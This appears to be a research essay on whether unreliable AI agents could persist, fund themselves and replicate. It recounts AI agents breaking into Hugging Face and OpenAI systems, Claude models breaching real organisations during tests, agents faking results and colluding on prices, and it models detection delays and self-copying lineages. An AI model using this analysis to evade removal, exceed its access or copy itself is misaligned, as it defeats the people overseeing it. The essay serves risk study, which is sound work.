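Noticing a failure means realising that something is wrong. Identifying the agent means knowing which one is responsible, and removing it means stopping it from acting. These steps can be days apart and don't have to happen in that order.

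An agent can keep trying until it is removed. The table shows the chance that an agent that tries every ten minutes succeeds at least once after it is noticed and before it is removed.

| Time from notice to removal | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 26% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 1 day | 99.9% | 76% | 13% |
| 1 week | practically 100% | practically 100% | 64% |
| 30 days | practically 100% | practically 100% | 99% |

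If p and d are both 1 per cent and the run ends as soon as a failure is noticed, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. If it is removed a day later instead, the chance rises to 88 per cent. For a single task, a slow response can therefore help the agent as much as poor detection. An agent that has to survive gains less from the delay, because removal still ends its run.

### The attack on Hugging Face

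Hugging Face removed the agents fairly quickly, two days after they entered its production systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which draws on the company's timeline, dates the first recovered action to 9 July, the entry into production to 11 July and the end of the agents' access to 13 July. But OpenAI's report says the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

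*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions recorded by Hugging Face failed. The attack succeeded despite these thousands of failures, which supports part of the retry argument. However, the agents used very capable models, and many of them worked together. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack.

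The intrusion spread over a weekend. Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed the response.

The model behind the attack was identified a week after the agents were removed. Hugging Face still did not know which model it was when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. Commercial models had refused to process the attack data, so its staff switched to an open-weight model and reconstructed the agents' actions in hours instead of days. The records were also confusing because, according to SANS, they were full of agents' monologues and test code that looked like malware.

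On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents inside its own research systems, but the activity at first seemed unrelated. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had therefore shut the agents out of its systems before OpenAI knew they were responsible.

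### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, within a day of the agents taking over an internal software service, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and the agents were allowed to continue.

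The agents continued until their activity overloaded the service on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline the next day and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had built another message board.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that the staff who dealt with the outage wiped the first board without knowing it existed. OpenAI's report specifies that the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the board or understand its importance, although other employees had seen it in May and June. One employee's discovery therefore does little to stop an agent unless it reaches someone who understands it and can act on it.

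Removing the agents from OpenAI's systems took longer than removing them from Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled the second message board. By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Remnants of the earlier activity had also allowed agents running on a different model to regain administrator access on 19 July.

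Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The tool still produced the alert that began the investigation. But an agent with such access might be able to interfere with the monitoring, so defenders cannot assume that d stays the same after a break-in.

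### Breaches that came to light months later

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had found all three cases by the next day and informed the organisations on 27 July.

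Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. In the most serious case, a model had obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data from a company's live database. Neither the company nor the operator had noticed, even though the operator had a complete record of what the model did.

Six of the 141,006 runs in the review were involved, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. Random checks are therefore a poor way to find rare incidents, but a full search can find them long after they happen. So even if an agent stops making attempts, its earlier ones can still be discovered as long as the records survive.

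In one of the three cases, an automatic system did respond quickly. The model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and the registry's security system removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. No one knew until long after the removal that a Claude model had made the package.

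In another run, however, the model identified its target as real and stopped by itself. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

The table compares the dated incidents. "Linked to agents" means that somebody connected the activity with the agents responsible.

| Incident | Began | Noticed | Linked to agents | Agents' access ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
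| First message board at OpenAI | 12 May | About 26 May, by an internal team | About 26 May | 5 July |
| Takeover of an internal OpenAI service | 26 June | 27 June, by a monitoring tool | 27 June | 5 July |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July, by AI-assisted detection | 20 July | 13 July |
| Agents gain control inside OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | 19 July, by a monitoring tool | 19 July | Removal began by 20 July |
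| Earliest breach by a Claude model | April | 23–24 July, by Anthropic's review | 24 July | No later than 23 July, when Anthropic stopped the tests |

Failures went unnoticed for anywhere from less than a day to about three months or more. The longest gap between notice and removal was nearly six weeks, for the first message board. In two of the five cases, the agent kept running because the people who noticed it did not stop it.

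### Ordinary intrusions and a lasting botnet

Human intruders can also stay hidden for days or weeks. The security company Mandiant reported that the intrusions it investigated in 2024 lasted a median of 11 days before detection. The median was 10 days when the victim discovered the intrusion and 26 days when an outsider, such as the police or another company, reported it. An agent that tries once every ten minutes would make about 1,600 attempts in 11 days. With p = 0.1 per cent, it would have an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But skilled intruders do not make thousands of clumsy attempts, so an unreliable agent might be detected sooner.

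Even after people notice a malicious program, they don't always remove it. Conficker, which spread between Windows computers and joined them into a remotely controllable network, or botnet, was discovered in November 2008. Within months, security companies and internet authorities were working together to cut off its makers' control. Microsoft still found it on 1.7 million computers in the last quarter of 2011, because removing it required action on each infected machine and many owners did nothing.

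Conficker needed much less than an AI agent does. It was a small program that used spare capacity on other people's computers, with no server rent to pay and no large model to run. Its persistence shows that a program may survive being discovered, but not that an agent could keep working under the same conditions.

### Why the known delays are a poor guide

A list of known incidents leaves out those that nobody has noticed, which makes delays look shorter than they are. Suppose half of all incidents are noticed after a week and half after two years. A list of this year's incidents compiled in October would contain nearly all of those noticed after a week and none of the others. The average delay on the list would be a week, but the true average would be about a year.

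Anthropic's cases could easily have stayed off the list. Anthropic looked for them because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI connected its agents with that attack partly because Hugging Face had noticed it. A week after its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that it was still finding accounts its agents had used on other services, including four in the Hugging Face incident, and still notifying the services' owners.

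Like the GitHub issue reports on coding agents, larger collections of incidents give no rate per attempt. One example is METR's count, reported by The Decoder, of 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

The agents in the table also ran on companies' machines, and the companies recorded their actions and often their reasoning. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to alter such records to deceive automatic graders, but that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs used by graders and monitors. No company would review the reasoning of an unattended agent on a rented server. The agent's host and the services it used would have only their own logs, and similar logs did not alert the two organisations that Anthropic reached.

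However, the tests lacked some protections that commercial services have. OpenAI offers customers a system in which a second model reviews risky actions, and says this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. The result is preliminary and comes from the company that sells the system. Such a check might cover an agent that calls a provider's model, but would not cover one that runs an open-weight model on its own machine.

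All of these incidents also involved break-ins, which security teams look for. An agent that struggles to install its own software or fill in an order form gives outsiders much less reason to investigate. For attempts that never leave the agent's own machine, d may be close to zero. The delays in these incidents are therefore better evidence about agents that attack others than about agents that fail quietly at ordinary tasks.

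## Can an unreliable agent pay for its retries?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computing that OpenAI paid for, so their thousands of failed actions cost them nothing. An agent that supports itself must pay for its failures. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average and costs c/p. At $0.20 an attempt and p = 2.5 per cent, a success takes an average of 40 attempts and costs $8, of which $7.80 goes on failures.

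An agent that spends an average of $8 per success makes $2 per sale on average if it charges $10 for each finished job. If it can charge only $5, it loses $3 per sale on average, and every retry adds to the expected loss. The agent makes money on average only if p is higher than c divided by the price, which is 2 per cent for the $10 job and 4 per cent for the $5 job.

### The break-even condition

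Qu and colleagues extend this comparison to all of an agent's costs. They call an agent self-funding when, over a period such as a week,

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue. The costs are model calls (C_inf), outside tools (C_tool), rented servers and storage (C_cloud), transaction fees (C_tx), and calls wasted on failures and retries (C_retry). At p = 2.5 per cent, 39 of every 40 attempts fail, so C_retry could easily be the largest cost. Penalties for declined payments and sales lost to bad reviews would make the condition harder to meet.

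The condition separates Level 1 from Level 2 of the four levels of independence that Qu and colleagues describe. At Level 1, a sponsor pays for the agent and can stop it by ending the process or revoking its credentials. A Level 2 agent controls its own money and at least breaks even, but its host can still shut it down, whatever its balance. A Level 3 agent can also start new instances elsewhere, and a Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies and code as conditions change. Each level builds on the one before, so an agent that cannot pay its bills stays at Level 1.

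Suppose the agent with $10 jobs also rents a server for $20 a month. Each attempt brings in $0.25 on average and costs $0.20, so the agent needs 400 attempts a month to pay for the server. At ten minutes each, these take less than three days. With exactly 400 attempts, the agent breaks even on average, but it needs at least ten sales to cover its costs in any given month. In about 46 per cent of months it will make nine or fewer.

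### Why a positive average is not enough

An agent with a profitable business can still go broke before it makes a sale. If it has money for 100 attempts, each with a p = 2.5 per cent chance of a sale, the chance that all of them fail is 0.975^100, or about 8 per cent. It can also go broke after a sale, because the ten dollars it earns pays for 50 more attempts, and there is a 28 per cent chance that all 50 fail.

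Let q be the probability that an agent with money for one attempt ever goes broke. It fails and is broke immediately with probability 0.975. Otherwise it has money for 50 attempts, and to go broke it must lose them all, one net step at a time. Therefore

q = 0.975 + 0.025q^50

The solution below 1 is q ≈ 0.9906. An agent with money for n attempts goes broke with probability q^n. The table omits the cost of the server and applies only if clients pay immediately.

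| Starting money | Attempts it pays for | Broke before the first sale | Ever broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50 | 28% | 62% |
| $20 | 100 | 8% | 39% |
| $40 | 200 | 0.6% | 15% |
| $100 | 500 | 0.0003% | 0.9% |

The agent with $20 therefore has a 39 per cent chance of eventually going broke, even though it earns an average return of 25 per cent on each attempt. If the price of a job fell to $9, that chance would rise to 58 per cent. At $8, the agent would break even on average and would be certain to go broke eventually.

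An agent needs more money if it is paid late. If it makes a $0.20 attempt every ten minutes without pause and waits 30 days for its first payment, it spends $864 on attempts before that payment arrives. Qu and colleagues expect a self-funding agent to keep reserves for failures and fluctuating income, but someone else has to provide the first reserve.

### Paid access or a small local model

The assumed $0.20 is close to real prices. Qu and colleagues cite the developer of MiniMax M2.5, who reports that the model costs about a dollar an hour to run under certain configurations, or 17 cents for ten minutes. Running it continuously at that rate would cost $24 a day, more than the OpenLife agents' daily allowance of $15. Qu and colleagues also note that popular agent frameworks such as OpenClaw can use a very large number of tokens, so an attempt can be expensive even with a cheap model.

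A small model on a machine that is already running costs much less per attempt. If the work draws an extra 200 watts and electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, a ten-minute attempt costs half a cent. The small model could then be 40 times less reliable than the paid one, with p = 0.0625 per cent, and a success would still cost $8.

But that success would take 1,600 attempts, or about 11 days, instead of under seven hours. If both agents worked all month and sold jobs at $10 each, the one with the paid model would make an average profit of $216, and the one with the small model $5.40. Both would earn the same return on their spending, but the second could not pay for a $20 server. A small model makes failures affordable but limits how much the agent can earn, so it suits an agent with very few other bills.

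The calculation also leaves out the cost of the machine. An agent that had to buy or rent the hardware would need to recover that cost from the same few sales. If someone else owns the machine and pays for the electricity, the agent's costs may be close to zero, but in Qu and colleagues' terms the owner is still its sponsor, even if unknowingly.

### Can agents earn money as freelancers?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly as paid freelance work. The projects included animation, architecture, audio editing and data analysis. The median project cost $200 and the mean was $632.60, and professionals needed 28.9 hours on average. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

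At launch, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5 per cent of projects. The acceptable work was worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about $7 per project attempted. Running Manus would therefore have lost money if the average attempt cost more than that. Common faults included corrupt files, missing parts and videos lasting eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

The best result has improved quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, less than a year after the launch. The next table divides each agent's spending limit per project by its success rate. For the launch tests, it uses the $30 limit given in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

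| Agent | Acceptable projects | Spending limit per project | Cost per acceptable project at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $950 |

These are upper limits, because the evaluators set the budgets so that most projects would not reach them. If Fable 5's acceptable projects were worth the average $632.60, it would earn about $100 per attempt and make a profit if it spent less than that. If they were worth about $287, as Manus's were, it would have to spend less than $45 per attempt. The benchmark does not show which value is closer to the truth, but its results make a profit at least conceivable for the best current model.

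A small agent could not count on the same results, because Fable 5 had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and, for some tasks, a powerful graphics processor. The 15.8 per cent already includes revision, since a second agent criticised each piece of work and the first kept revising until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. To try again after that, an agent would need another project, because few clients would let a freelancer submit forty versions.

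An agent could raise p by accepting only the kinds of work it does well. At launch, the successes were mainly in audio, images, report writing and data visualisation. The agent need not avoid long projects, because the newer models succeeded about as often on projects that had taken people a long time as on shorter ones. It might therefore profit from seeking well-paid projects. In METR's software tasks, by contrast, longer tasks are harder.

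But the agent would also have to detect when its work was good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human decisions about earlier models' work. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 per cent. Even if the judge accepted every project that people accepted, nearly two thirds of the work it passed would be unacceptable to the client.

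The index also leaves out much of a freelancer's job. The researchers supplied the projects, excluded those that required contact with the client, and paid the agents nothing. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even a high score on such self-contained tasks would not show that an AI can do a whole job. An agent that sells its services must also find customers and persuade them to hire it, and each failed application adds to its costs before the work begins.

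Prices may also fall, because clients have little reason to pay much more than a model costs to run when many people can run the same one. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that the freelance platform Upwork acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, the jobs a weak agent would most likely seek. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90 per cent over a year, while the average income from each fell by 13 per cent. A 13 per cent cut in the $10 price would reduce the example agent's profit per sale from $2 to $0.70.

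### Profits in simulated businesses

A business that buys and sells goods needs less professional skill. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged them $2 a day. The agents ordered stock by email, set prices and restocked through a second agent that stood in for a human worker. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, which included unsold stock.

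| Operator | Mean net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its money on average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in the worst one. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered when it had not arrived, failed to stock the machine and announced that it was closing the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. The agent still had most of its money, so its income stopped because of its mistake about the delivery rather than bankruptcy.

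Net worth also overstates what an agent could spend. Of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash, because the agents had put their earnings into inventory, which they could not use to pay for hosting. The score also left out the cost of running the model. Most runs used around 25 million tokens, which would cost $125 at an assumed average price of $5 per million, or about 30 per cent of o3-mini's average gain.

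These models are old, and newer ones earn more. The second version of the benchmark lasts a full simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refunds, and scores cash instead of net worth. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000 on it, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a related competition between three models, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models also coordinated their prices, so part of the income may have come from a practice that would be illegal in a real market.

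A simpler program may be better value than an agent. *AutoVend* (2026) extends the vending problem to a network of machines, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than fixed stock-control rules, which need no model calls.

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran groups of six agents in simulated worlds for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day to stay alive and 0.08 per model call, and stopped permanently at zero. The only new energy came from three cybersecurity tasks a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

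In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, the agents solved 62 tasks and earned 944 units, roughly a quarter of the about 3,840 units they owed for 18,349 calls and in daily charges. They stayed active for 11 days on average. Although 70 per cent of their submissions were correct, they made only 89, too few to cover what they owed. They also spent energy on messages, elections and waiting.

### Real shops with human help

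Andon Labs, the company founded by Backlund and Petersson, also tried the idea with real money. In mid-2025 it worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for several weeks. The model chose stock, set prices and handled orders. According to IntuitionLabs, the shop lost money at first because of a discount scheme and other errors. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that a similar machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal ran into trouble when people quickly manipulated the agent.

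*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the experiment grew into larger businesses within a year. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a random selection of goods with far too many candles.

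Reports about the shop's finances conflict. Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, quotes Backlund as saying that Luna was making a profit. The day before, SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) had reported no profit yet, and *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* put total revenue at only $2,000. That would cover little of the wages and rent for a San Francisco shop, so Backlund probably did not mean profit after all costs. The founders told KTVU that a profit within three months was unlikely.

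A few weeks is too short a time to judge a new shop, and many human owners also lose money at first. But even if the shop became profitable, it would not show that an agent could survive unattended. Its founders supplied the lease and the money, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants serving customers and restocking shelves. Hiring people is a legitimate way to run a business, but an agent with $20 cannot afford to start that way.

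### Has any agent covered its full costs alone?

The OpenLife agents, which come closest to a real trial of self-funding, did not cover their costs even with human help that they did not pay for. Individual success stories usually give income without costs. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who said his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. Running a model all week at a dollar an hour would cost $168, leaving $32 for hosting, tools and other costs. One good week also does not show that readers or advertisers would keep paying.

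Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, is a stronger example because press coverage described it as a crypto millionaire. A million dollars would cover OpenLife's $15 a day for more than 180 years, so one windfall could make the cost of retries irrelevant. Qu and colleagues still count Truth Terminal as only partly independent, and note that most agents of this kind depend on issuing novelty cryptocurrencies, which makes them vulnerable to changes in platform rules. Such a windfall also depends on public attention and speculation, which an agent cannot reliably produce by trying again.

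In the published evidence, no agent has covered the costs of its model, hosting, failures and human labour from its own earnings without help. One may still exist, because an operator with a profitable agent might not disclose it. Qu and colleagues also find little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods, but they reply to sceptics that an agent only needs to be profitable in one narrow field, or some of the time. This is reasonable, and the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent on the Remote Labor Index makes it more plausible for the strongest models. This condition is much harder for a weak agent to meet, because it needs more attempts for each sale and has to compete on price with agents that need fewer.

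## Can copies outlast the failure of single instances?

An agent that runs as a single instance depends on one machine, one pool of money and one set of accounts. If it can make working copies of itself, a mistake that destroys one instance leaves the others running. Sandberg and Armstrong proposed copying for this reason. But an unreliable agent will also fail at most of its attempts to copy itself. Copying helps only if instances make new copies faster than existing ones are destroyed.

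### Family names and lineages

In 1873, the English scientist Francis Galton asked how many sons each generation of a family must have, on average, for the family name to continue forever. Henry William Watson worked on the problem with him, and mathematicians now call their model the Galton–Watson process. *Branching processes* (Zitkovic, 2014) explains it for students. The process starts with one individual, which leaves a random number of offspring. Each of them then leaves its own offspring, with the same probabilities and independently of the others. The family dies out when a generation has no members.

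For AI agents, the individuals are instances, and a lineage is an instance and all its descendants. The mean offspring number, m, is the average number of working copies an instance makes before ruin. The nth generation has m^n members on average. If m is 0.9, the fiftieth generation averages 0.005 members, so the lineage has almost certainly ended by then. A lineage also dies out eventually if m is exactly 1, unless every instance makes exactly one copy. If m is above 1, the lineage has some chance of lasting forever, but it can still die out, because the first instance may be ruined before it makes a copy.

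To calculate the risk, let s be the probability that a lineage with one founder dies out. If the founder leaves k copies, each copy starts a lineage of its own, and all k of these die out with probability s^k. The function G(s) is the average of s^k over every possible number of copies, weighted by how likely each number is:

G(s) = P(0) + P(1)s + P(2)s² + P(3)s³ + …

Here P(k) is the probability that an instance leaves k copies. The founder's lineage dies out exactly when all its copies' lineages do, so s must satisfy

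G(s) = s

The equation always has the solution s = 1, but there may be a smaller one. Zitkovic proves that the probability of extinction is the smallest non-negative solution. The chance that the lineage has died out by the first generation after the founder is G(0), by the second it is G(G(0)), and so on. These chances rise with each generation but never exceed any non-negative solution, so they converge to the smallest one.

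Two lineages with the same m can have very different risks of dying out. If m is 2 because every instance leaves exactly two copies, the lineage never dies out. If 2 per cent of instances leave a hundred copies and the rest leave none, m is still 2, but the lineage dies out 98 per cent of the time. This could happen if only a few instances ended up on machines where copying was easy.

### The ratio of p to r

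In the case that matches retrying, the task is to make a working copy. Each attempt produces one with probability p, ends in ruin with probability r, and otherwise changes nothing. After one attempt by the founder, there are therefore two instances, none or one, and

s = r + (1 − p − r)s + ps²

This rearranges to

(1 − s)(r − ps) = 0

The solutions are s = 1 and s = r/p. If p is greater than r, the lineage dies out with probability r/p. Otherwise it is certain to die out.

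As in Galton's question, a lineage can survive indefinitely only if each instance produces more than one copy on average. An instance makes an average of 1/r attempts before ruin, and each attempt produces a copy with probability p, so the average number of copies is p/r. This exceeds one exactly when p exceeds r.

In an example from Zitkovic, a bacterium dies with probability 1/4, stays the same with probability 1/4 and splits in two with probability 1/2 in each unit of time. The descendants of one bacterium die out with probability 1/2. Those of a hundred bacteria all die out with probability (1/2)^100, because each of the hundred families dies out independently of the others.

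| Success rate (p) | Ruin rate (r) | Mean offspring number | One founder's lineage dies out | Ten founders' lineages all die out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 2% | practically never |
| 5% | 1% | 5 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 5% | 4% | 1.25 | 80% | 11% |
| 5% | 5% or more | 1 or less | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 5 | 20% | 0.00001% |

The last row supports the retry argument. An agent that fails in 99.5 per cent of its attempts to copy itself can still start a lasting lineage if just one attempt in a thousand ends in ruin. This lineage would grow much more slowly than the one in the second row, but its chance of dying out is the same.

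At p = 5 per cent and r = 4 per cent, the founder has a 56 per cent chance of making at least one copy before ruin, but the lineage has only a 20 per cent chance of lasting. Making one copy doesn't ensure that the lineage lasts, because the copy faces the same odds as the founder.

A lineage like this is most likely to die out early. If every instance makes one attempt per round, about 72 per cent of such lineages would die out within the first 100 rounds (about 17 hours at ten minutes per attempt), and only another 8 per cent would die out later. Those still running after 100 rounds would have nearly ten instances on average, but many would have reached their size through early luck.

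Epidemiologists use the same r/p formula in different notation. *Modelling the Transmission Dynamics of Tuberculosis in the Ashanti Region of Ghana* calculates the chance that an outbreak dies out as 1/R₀, where R₀ is the average number of people one case infects.

*Modelling the Transmission Dynamics of Tuberculosis in the Ashanti Region of Ghana* also includes people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. An outbreak that starts with such a person is more likely to die out than one that starts with an infectious person, because the person may die before becoming infectious. Similarly, a copy that is in place but not yet working may fail before it starts. If a working instance's lineage has a 20 per cent chance of dying out, and a fifth of new copies never start working, a lineage that begins with a new copy has a 36 per cent chance of dying out.

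### How a lineage outlives its members

Every instance in these examples is eventually ruined. At r = 4 per cent, an instance makes 25 attempts on average and has about a 0.03 per cent chance of still running after 200. Its lineage, however, has a 22 per cent chance of still existing after 200 rounds. If it does, almost all of its instances will have been created after the start.

The lineage can last because it usually grows if it survives its first generations, and extinction becomes less likely as it grows. The chance of eventual extinction is 80 per cent with one instance left, 11 per cent with ten, and about one in 70,000 with fifty. Unlike a single agent, a lineage can therefore last indefinitely even if its instances never get safer.

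A lineage of copies does not have to grow quickly to be likely to survive. Suppose each instance has a 1 per cent risk of ruin in every period, and the survivors replace any losses before the next period. The lineage keeps one instance for the first nine periods, two from the tenth, three from the hundredth, and so on. The chances of losing every instance in each period add up to 9 per cent over the first nine periods, 0.9 per cent over the next 90 and 0.09 per cent over the next 900. The total over all time is 10 per cent, so the lineage has at least a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever, although it has only seven instances after a million periods. These figures assume that instances fail independently and always find somewhere to run, which may not be true of copies of one model.

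Copying could make a large difference to an agent with ordinary upkeep. The earlier agent with four necessary tasks a month, each with p = 5 per cent and r = 0.1 per cent, had a 39 per cent chance of lasting a year. Its chance of ruin is about 7.6 per cent a month, so it lasts 13 months on average. To have any chance of founding a lasting lineage, it must average slightly more than one working copy in that time. If it made a working copy in 20 per cent of months, its lineage would have a 38 per cent chance of dying out.

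Below the threshold, copying can still delay extinction. If p and r are both 0.1 per cent, extinction is certain, but the lineage has about a 9 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 rounds. A single instance that made no copies would have a 0.005 per cent chance.

#### What copies do for an agent's money

Copies do not protect against every kind of ruin. The agent that sold $10 jobs and paid $0.20 per attempt had a 15 per cent chance of ever going broke if it started with $40. If it split the money between two instances, each would start with $20 and have a 39 per cent chance of going broke. The chance that both go broke is 0.39², or 15 per cent, the same as for a single instance with $40.

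This is because the bankruptcy equation has the same form as G(s) = s. The money for one attempt is either lost or becomes enough for fifty, so it behaves like a population, and dividing it between two accounts doesn't change the chance of bankruptcy. If each instance also has to rent its own server, dividing the money makes bankruptcy more likely. Copies still help if one instance deletes its program or loses its keys, but each copy has to earn enough to cover its own costs or take money from the others.

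### The same threshold in computer viruses

Computer viruses provide some evidence about how such lineages behave in practice. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, drew on six years of incident records from several hundred thousand PCs. In their models, a virus's birth rate is the daily chance that an infected computer infects another, and its death rate is the daily chance that someone discovers and removes the infection. A virus can spread only if its birth rate exceeds its death rate, and even then it may die out before it spreads far.

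Thousands of viruses existed for the DOS operating system, but fewer than 10 per cent had caused an incident on the monitored computers. Ten viruses accounted for more than two thirds of the incidents in the latest year, and most of the hundred or so others appeared only once. This is roughly what one would expect if most lineages die out early and a few succeed. However, the total includes viruses that existed only in researchers' collections and may never have had a chance to spread, so the share that caused no incidents does not measure the extinction rate.

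A change in the environment can push a virus below the threshold even if no one is trying to remove it. The Brain virus spread through floppy disks that people used to start their computers. Once most computers started from a hard disk, the virus had far fewer chances to spread, and White and colleagues saw it only once after 1990. They judged that changes in computers and operating systems had affected the worldwide spread of viruses more than anti-virus software had. A hosting company that changed its sign-up procedure could reduce p for every instance that relied on it.

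A brief rise in the death rate is less effective. In early 1992, news reports predicted that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on millions of computers on 6 March. People searched their machines and found many viruses, most of them not Michelangelo. Reported incidents fell for a few months, then rose again, because the searches had removed many infections but the remaining ones could spread as before.

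Defenders can therefore eliminate a lineage without finding every copy at once, as long as they keep destroying instances faster than it makes new ones. This can take a long time if the margin is small. Suppose a lineage has 1,000 instances, with p = 4.5 per cent and r = 5 per cent. It shrinks by 0.5 per cent per round on average, so the expected number of instances falls below one after about 1,400 rounds, or eight weeks at one round an hour.

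### How often agents succeed in copying a model

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, measured something close to p. An agent had to break into another machine and set up a copy of a language model there, and a run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. At the second and third steps, the copy from an earlier step acted as the agent and had to produce the next copy.

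| Agent | Step | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | First | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% (9 of 124) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Second | 9% (10 of 114) | 9% (10 of 114) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Third | 6% (6 of 94) | 1.4% (6 of 421) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | First | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% (16 of 59) |
| GPT-5.4 | First | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% (12 of 82) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First | 81% (29 of 36) | 72.5% (29 of 40) |

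The targets were easy because each had one simple weakness and no defences, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. The rates are therefore better read as upper limits for these models and tools than as estimates of how often they would succeed on the open internet.

The decline from 19 to 6 per cent does not show that copies get worse with each generation, because the steps used different targets and the samples are small. Six successes in 94 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 13 per cent. Air and colleagues report that the copies mostly kept their abilities. In a separate test with Qwen3.6-27B, a chain of copies crossed four machines on three continents in under three hours, with no human help after the start. This shows that such a chain is possible, but a single completed chain is not enough to estimate how often one would succeed.

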